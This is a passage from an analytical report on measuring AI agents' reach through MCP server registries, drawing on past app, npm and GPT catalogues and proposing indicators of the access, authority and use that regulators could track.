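*Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025) describes an extreme case, the package is-number, which checks whether a value is a number. It has four contributors and had not been updated in six years, so a filter for abandoned or insignificant projects might well remove it. Yet GitHub listed 25.7 million users, and one person pushing for improvements put its downloads at 69 million a week. The popular code-checking tool eslint depends on it, directly or through other packages. When asked why anyone used such a package, one developer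 said it was in one of their configuration files.

Weighting npm packages by downloads would put is-number, which checks whether a value is a number, near the top. That weighting suits someone worried about a package that millions rely on and four people have worked on, but it makes no sense for measuring what software can do.

Most MCP servers are closer to apps in this respect, since an agent calls them directly and losing one affects only the people who had connected it. Gateways and the protocol's software development kits are closer to packages, and one fault in a popular kit could affect thousands of servers.

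### ChatGPT's plugins and custom GPTs

OpenAI introduced plugins in 2023 to let ChatGPT use outside services, which makes them the nearest predecessor to today's connectors. *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (2024) sorted the plugins in OpenAI's store into 21 categories. The largest, data and research, had 12.9% of the plugins, and the study took this as a sign of strong interest in using ChatGPT for such work. But the percentages describe only what developers published, so a category with 2% of the plugins could have had most of the users.

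OpenAI then replaced plugins with custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions. A GPT can also connect to an outside service, but it doesn't have to. One that only changes ChatGPT's writing style raises the count without extending what the model can reach.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) describes a 5% sample in which nearly 9,000 GPTs appeared in the first month after the November 2023 launch, and the total reached about 12,500 by the end of the second. Scaled to the full population, these counts are around 180,000 and 250,000. Growth slowed after 19 January 2024, and the study suggests that the initial excitement was fading.

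*GPTs Window Shopping* (2024), which collected 334,000 GPTs, found that people created them mainly around OpenAI's two major announcements about its GPT store. Many creators who promoted their GPTs on one outside directory were trying to send visitors to blogs or paid websites. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) found that two outside directories had levelled off after rapid growth and that only a small portion of the GPTs received updates. One of those directories listed more than 160,000 GPTs without a category.

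All this suggests that the totals mostly measured how easy GPTs were to make and how much attention OpenAI had drawn to them. The rush to make GPTs was over in about ten weeks, but the official MCP registry was still gaining about 195 servers a day in August 2026, almost a year after it opened.

ChatGPT's current app directory, which opened to outside developers in December 2025, is OpenAI's third public list of add-ons in under three years. A count of plugins would have fallen to zero when OpenAI withdrew them, even though ChatGPT later gained other ways to use outside services.

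### Which corrections would have helped

Removing dead entries would have cut ProgrammableWeb's total by more than half, but someone would have had to test the APIs, because the directory's own labels identified only 15% of the dead ones. It would have reduced the GPT count much less. The researchers with the 5% sample could not reach 1,813 GPTs, at most about 15%, and the rest worked, whether or not there was demand for them.

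The official MCP registry resembles ProgrammableWeb more than an app store, because it almost never loses an entry. The gap between its total and the number of working servers will probably grow unless its operators start removing entries for dead servers.

Weighting counts by use works best when each unit of use reflects a person's decision. It would have shown that Google's app purge was minor and that AI assistants had come into wide use. It works badly on npm, where machines download packages automatically because other packages depend on them. Download figures for MCP servers have the same weakness.

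Nobody seems to have weighted the earlier lists by permissions, so they can't directly show whether doing so makes the counts more accurate. ProgrammableWeb counted an API for looking up maps and one for taking payments equally. On npm, trivial packages can expose a project to about as many vulnerabilities as larger ones, although they do far less, so judging access from a short description can be misleading.

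Uncorrected counts were still informative in a few situations. The early acceleration in ProgrammableWeb's listings was real, and the people compiling them noticed trends that the total didn't show, including companies whose only product was an API. The rise in new iPhone apps in 2025 indicated that software had become easier to develop, not that people were using apps more. Counts of new MCP servers may likewise be most useful as a measure of how little work it takes to publish one.

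### An app waits for a person

Phone users have limited time, so 34 apps a month may be close to the most they will use, however many the stores offer. Agents don't have that limit and can search thousands of tool descriptions in moments. Postman describes agents calling APIs thousands of times a second. An agent might find an obscure server that its user has never heard of and use it only once. If this becomes common, little-used servers will matter more to agents than little-used apps did to people, and removing half of a registry could do more harm than Google's purge did.

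There are reasons to doubt that it will. An agent normally chooses only among the tools someone has connected, and models tend to choose servers with well-written descriptions. MCP downloads are also more concentrated than app downloads, although this mostly reflects which servers programmers install rather than which ones agents would pick.

If agents start choosing their own servers, npm may be a better guide than the app stores, because on npm software also selects software. A neglected server could become part of millions of tasks with hardly anyone deciding to use it, as the package is-number became part of millions of projects. Platforms that log tool calls could check for this by comparing agents that search a whole registry with agents limited to servers their users have picked. If the searching agents spread their calls over many more servers, the app stores will be a poor guide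 to the long tail of servers.

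## Combining the measures into one indicator

A single indicator of what agents can reach would have to combine several quantities: which systems have integrations, whether those integrations work, how many agents are connected, what the agents may do, and how often they do it. It could look like this:

$$I = \sum_{s \in D} q_s\, n_s\, a_s\, u_s + G$$

- $D$ is the set of distinct systems that have at least one dedicated integration.
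- $q_s$ is the chance that a working route to system *s* exists.
- $n_s$ is the number of agents connected to *s*.
- $a_s$ is the average authority of those agents, for instance on the four-factor score, where reading a public page scores 1 and an irreversible, unapproved change to a whole organisation's private data scores 1,000.
- $u_s$ is the number of operations that an average connected agent performs on *s* in a month.

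$G$ covers general-purpose tools, because nobody can list their systems in advance:

$$G = \sum_{g} n_g\, a_g\, u_g$$

Here *g* runs over the kinds of tool (shell, code execution, browser, computer use), $n_g$ is the number of agents that have a tool of that kind, $u_g$ is the number of operations each agent performs through it in a month, and $a_g$ is the average authority behind those operations. Each operation counts in only one of the two terms, depending on the tool that carried it out. The formula counts operations instead of tool calls because one call to a code tool can send hundreds of requests.

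If a system has several servers that fail independently, and server *i* starts with probability $p_i$, then

$$q_s = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

If three servers each start 48.8% of the time, independently of one another, at least one will start 87% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since an outage at the service itself would stop all three. If an analyst takes $u_s$ from a log of successful operations, $q_s$ should be 1, because the log already leaves out the failures.

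### What multiplying by use does

The following hypothetical systems all have working routes.

| System | Agents | Authority | Operations per agent per month | Without use | With use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | 10,000 | 1 | 30 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Payment account | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Company backups, with permission to delete | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

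With use included, the weather service accounts for 97% of the total and the backups add nothing. If one agent then deleted a backup, the total would rise from 310,000 to 311,000, an increase of only 0.3%. An economist who wants to know how much work agents do might accept that result, but a security team could not.

Leaving out $u_s$ and $u_g$ gives a measure of exposure, which fits the definition of reach better because an agent has reach once it has permission. This measure also counts the three systems equally, giving the weather service as much weight as the backups, so the choice of authority weights matters more.

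### Who holds each number

| Quantity | Who can measure it | What outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | Researchers, by tracing public code; organisations, for their internal systems | A map from servers to systems |
| $q_s$ | Anyone, for local servers; the operators, for remote ones | Access to remote servers that require a login |
| $n_s$ | Assistant makers and hosting platforms | The number of users of each connector |
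| $a_s$ | Deploying organisations and the services that issue tokens | Any count of the scopes that users have granted |
| $u_s$ | Assistant makers, gateways and server operators | Absolute numbers, and the share that change data |
| $n_g$, $u_g$ | Assistant makers, for built-in tools; organisations, for the rest | Nearly everything |
| $a_g$ | Deploying organisations | Which credentials are on the machine or in the browser |

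Registries provide only part of the data for the first row, because their entries contain no tool definitions. For the last two rows, an assistant maker can see that an agent ran a command, while the employer knows which keys were on the laptop. They would have to combine their records to calculate $G$.

### Running the public figures through the formula

The official registry had 24,135 entries on 22 August 2026. Afsar could test the 7,258 active servers that developers had published on npm for local use, and 195 of the 400 in the random draw started:

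$$7{,}258 \times \frac{195}{400} \approx 3{,}540$$

About 3,540 of these servers would therefore start on the first attempt without a key. The other 16,877 entries, 70% of the registry, have no comparable start rate.

The next step is to find out how many distinct systems the 3,540 servers lead to. A few people could trace the 195 working servers by hand, but the number of systems would not grow in proportion to the number of servers. If the 195 led to 150 systems, multiplying by 3,540/195 would give about 2,720. The true number would probably be well below that, because a larger sample would include more servers for the same systems, such as Gmail and GitHub.

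The number of connected agents is also missing. Smithery publishes connection counts for servers in its own directory, many of which it hosts, but Afsar's start rate applies to a different group, local packages in the official registry. No public figures on authority or use cover the 3,540 servers, so even the first term of the formula cannot be calculated in full.

#### Why the remaining rates can't fill the gap

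It is tempting to continue with percentages from other studies. Kim and colleagues flagged 5.9% of repositories as possible near-identical copies, and 57.6% of the servers in Stein's sample had at least one action tool. Multiplying gives

$$3{,}540 \times 0.941 \times 0.576 \approx 1{,}920$$

distinct working servers that can change something. But the three rates describe different collections. Afsar drew from npm packages in the official registry, Kim and colleagues from three directories, and Stein from starred GitHub projects and Smithery.

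The multiplication could fail even if all the rates came from the same servers. If a share $P(A)$ of servers start and a share $P(B)$ have action tools, the share that do both can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\ P(A) + P(B) - 1) \ \le\ P(A \cap B)\ \le\ \min(P(A), P(B))$$

With 48.8% of servers having one property and 57.6% the other, the share with both is between 6.4% and 48.8%, or roughly 460 to 3,540 of the 7,258 servers. Multiplying the percentages gives a single figure in that range, but assumes that the two properties are unrelated. They probably are related, because servers that change private data usually need a key and Afsar's program didn't supply one.

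Multiplying two rates works when the second is measured among cases that met the first condition, as in Kraishan. A scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for accepting network connections without a login. Kraishan checked 42 of those warnings by hand and found 30 correct. Multiplying 9.57% by 30/42 lowers the estimate to about 6.8%.

An indicator needs the same design. Researchers would draw a few hundred entries from the whole registry and record whether each one starts, what it connects to and what it can change. Afsar has released the result for every sampled entry, so others could begin with the 195 local servers that worked. Researchers still could not learn from such a sample how many agents are connected or what permissions they have.

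### Four series with four growth rates

The public series differ so much in their growth that the choice of series can decide the conclusion.

| Series | Type of number | Period | Growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official registry entries | Running total | 14 July to 22 August 2026 | 46% | 72 days |
| Downloads of MCP developer kits | Monthly | November 2025 to November 2026 | About 8-fold | 4 months |
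| MCP calls by ChatGPT users | Relative to January | January to August 2026 | 98-fold | 1 month |
| New GitHub repositories that pass the filter | Monthly | March 2025 to March 2026 | 2.2-fold | 11 months |

The doubling times put the series in a common unit, but the first series is a running total and the others measure activity in a period. The registry gained about 174 servers a day from May to July 2026 and about 195 a day between Afsar's two sweeps, so its publication rate grew by only about 12%.

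Forecasts depend heavily on whether the registry grows by a constant percentage or a constant number of entries. A year after the second sweep, it would have about 825,000 entries if it kept growing by 46% every 39 days, but about 95,000 if it kept gaining 195 a day. The only outside check on the second sweep is StackOne's *The MCP Registry*, a guide from an integration company, which gives just over 23,700 servers on 20 August. Subtracting two days' growth from Afsar's total gives 23,745. This close match supports the total but doesn't show which forecast is more accurate.

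#### Watching only one of them

Chidambaram and colleagues count 4,026 new MCP repositories on GitHub in March 2026, after which the monthly number fell by about 15% a month. They attribute the fall mainly to their filter, which is harder for recent projects to pass. The registry was growing quickly in the same months. More servers were also becoming remote, and a company can run a remote server without publishing its code. Someone who followed only GitHub would probably have missed these changes and decided by June 2026 that MCP was past its peak.

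Server publication in the registry rose slightly over the summer, while ChatGPT users' calls more than doubled in August alone, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The two series are consistent because existing servers can handle many more calls without anyone publishing new ones. An observer who followed only the registry might therefore have inferred that use had also risen only slightly.

The call series would mislead in a different way, because calls can multiply while users' accounts and permissions stay the same. The activity measure would then rise greatly while the exposure measure hardly changed. The series also covers only one company and gives no absolute numbers, so it can't be combined with calls from other assistants.

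Soria Parra and Delimarsky report downloads of developer kits, which fall between these extremes. Download counts are hard to interpret on their own because any program that uses a kit can add to them.

#### Dates that look like creation dates

An analyst with only one copy of the registry can't reconstruct its growth from the publication dates, because the registry rewrites a server's date whenever its developer publishes a new version. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* reports that its first analysis relied on these dates and got a result that was plausible and internally consistent but wrong. In one comparison, all 225 servers with a new version also had a new date.

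The same field suggests that the registry's spring growth may be overstated. The study finds that 70.4% of servers had a current version less than 90 days old. If that refers to its last copy, from 28 July, about 5,600 servers had versions from before May, yet the study counted only 3,510 servers on 30 April. Either the percentage comes from a later copy or the early copies missed some servers. If they missed at least 2,100, the registry gained at most 150 servers a day between those dates, not 174. Afsar's two complete sweeps do not depend on the early copies.

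### Inflated counts and changes in meaning

People have reasons to publish servers that nobody needs. StackOne recommends the official registry to companies that offer a server as a product because most other catalogues read from it, so one entry can appear in a dozen directories within hours. If all those directories grow together, their totals are not independent evidence of growth.

The MCP Registry does little to prevent this. Its moderation policy prohibits mass-created servers and those that don't function or only return marketing text. It allows low-quality servers and any number of servers that do the same thing, and it tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Publishers must prove that they control the name they publish under, for example through a GitHub account or a web domain, according to the registry's description of its spam controls. This makes it harder to impersonate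 another company but doesn't stop one account from publishing hundreds of servers.

#### A topic that may be one publisher

Chidambaram and colleagues found 67 GitHub accounts with at least ten MCP repositories each. Together, these accounts had 1,649 repositories, or 4.9% of the collection. One account had 295, which appeared to come from a template. The researchers kept them because they had no principled reason to remove them.

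Their analysis of subjects also found a group of repositories about compliance with the EU's AI Act, which went from three before January 2026 to 307 after it. They describe this as an emerging niche. However, the words that best distinguish the group include "meok" and "labs", which look like a publisher's name, and the group is about as large as the templated account's output. They don't connect the two, but if these are mostly the same repositories, the niche is largely the work of one publisher.

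By February 2026, AI coding agents were helping to write most of the new servers in Stein's data, so publishing at this scale hardly requires a template any more.

#### When the rules change

The registry's total could also fall without any agent losing access. Afsar found that 37.5% of the tested local servers failed to start for reasons other than an obvious lack of credentials. If the registry's maintainers enforced their rule against servers that don't function, they might remove as many as 2,700 of these entries, which would cut the total by 11%. The registry is also still a preview, and the policy warns that the maintainers may reset its data. Even after a server is deleted, its record stays available with the status "deleted", so two programs that treat that status differently will report different totals on the same day.

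Organisations can shrink a count as easily as inflate it. If a regulator set a reporting threshold of 100 tools, a company with 300 could stay under it by putting them all behind one code tool.

Stein expects tool monitoring to become less informative about particular industries as general-purpose tools spread, because a browser's description doesn't reveal whether an agent uses it for payroll or shopping. One suggestion is to monitor skills, written workflows that tell an agent how to use its tools for a task. A skill for filing tax returns would show the purpose that the browser's description leaves out. Soria Parra and Delimarsky date a test version of skills for MCP to October 2026. But skills are even easier to write than servers, so a count of them would have the same problem with unused entries.

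### How institutions use these measures

The UK AI Security Institute built its tool monitor as part of a continuing collaboration with the Bank of England. The financial authorities wanted early signs that agents were starting to make payments, and Stein's count of payment servers was a trial of the method. Stein proposed using the count with other evidence. A rise in payment servers would help officials decide which firms to interview and what usage data to request.

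Stein also rates four ways of monitoring agents:

| | Public tools | Web scraping | Interviews and surveys | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives early signs | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Covers many uses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Identifies who uses agents | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Covers high-stakes uses | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Is cheap and available | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

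These ratings are judgements. The evidence that public tools give early signs comes mainly from a few products, such as Coinbase's wallet, for which a public server came first. Usage data gets only "partly" for high-stakes uses because AI companies probably can't observe the most sensitive ones. A financial regulator can require a bank to describe such uses.

Surveys can also supply parts of the authority term that registries lack. Stein cites a survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues in which 68% of deployers restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Usage data can show how far download figures are skewed towards programmers. Software and IT work made up 90% of server downloads in Stein's data and about 80% of uses on Smithery.

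For finance, Stein proposes measuring agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated their activity is in particular markets or hours, and how similarly agents behave. These measures don't require a count of tools, but payment firms would need to know which transactions came from agents, and outside services currently have no standard way to tell an agent from the person whose token it uses. Stein points to earlier proposals for agent IDs, which would make such reporting possible.

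The AI Agent Index catalogues agents instead of tools. In the version Stein cites, Casper, Bailey and colleagues documented 67 deployed systems, about 50 of which specialised in software engineering or computer use. Staufer, Feng and colleagues published an edition for 2025 that covers agents' technical and safety features. The index would be a good place to record whether a product comes with a shell or a browser and whether it asks for approval by default, which would help with the general-purpose term. It would still need user numbers from developers, because a product with ten users and one with ten million each take up one entry.

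The official registry could also store each server's tool definitions, which would let researchers see when a developer added a tool that deletes data. Kraishan recommends changes to the registry's design, as well as pinning, which keeps an application on the version its user approved.

### Five readings

A small set of separate readings would avoid most of these problems:

| Reading | Who could publish it |
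|---|---|
| Distinct systems reached by working public servers, in a random sample followed through every stage | Researchers |
| Accounts with at least one connection that can change data | Assistant makers |
| Connections that allow an irreversible operation without approval | Assistant makers and deploying organisations |
| Operations per month that change data, as an absolute number | Assistant makers and gateway companies |
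| Agents with a general-purpose tool and either an open network or signed-in accounts | Assistant makers and deploying organisations |

These five readings respond sensibly to cases that distort a plain count. If AI agents published 10,000 more Gmail servers, none of them would change much. If a company replaced 300 tools with one code tool, the fourth reading would stay the same as long as the company counted operations, and the fifth would rise if the tool had open network access.

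The first reading needs regular updates because servers change what they connect to. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 20% of later description changes among servers already on the list. It recommends checking an entry whenever its text changes and periodically checking all entries. Text changes came to about 39 a day across the registry, or less than one a day for a sample of a few hundred servers. Tools can change while the description stays the same, so the periodic checks matter more for this reading than for tracking the descriptions themselves.

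#### The case for a single number

One number is easier to follow over time than five. With five measures, a company can advertise the one that looks best, and a government can pick the one that supports its existing plans. The 98-fold rise in ChatGPT's calls shows how this happens, since the ratio is striking but is given without a starting figure.

Combining the measures would require weights that nobody has a good way to set. A consumer price index can combine thousands of prices because surveys of household spending show how much of a typical budget goes to each item. No comparable survey shows how much a deleted database should count relative to a calendar edit.

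Multiplying the measures together can also hide changes that offset each other. Suppose 1,000 agents have an average authority of 100, and a year later 10,000 agents have an average of 10. The exposure measure is 100,000 both times. In the first year the main worry might be a serious accident at one company, and in the second a small fault that affects thousands of people at once. Reporting the two measures separately would show that the number of agents had risen tenfold and their average authority had fallen to a tenth.

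A product of the measures also can't be calculated without the authority term, and an analyst who guesses that term makes the whole result a guess. Researchers who report the measures separately could publish the first one now and add the others if companies release the data.

Cherry-picking is easier to prevent than bad weighting. Publishers could agree to release all their readings on the same date, as absolute numbers, under definitions fixed in advance. A regulator could also decide beforehand how it would respond to a change. For example, it could plan to question firms if the number of irreversible connections without approval doubled within six months.

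The single indicator makes more sense inside one organisation. A company whose agents all work through one gateway can record connections, permissions and operations for the same agents, and its security staff can choose the weights. It would still have to log shells and browsers separately, because their traffic may bypass the gateway. The company could use the resulting number to track its exposure from month to month, but could compare it with another company's only if both used the same weights.
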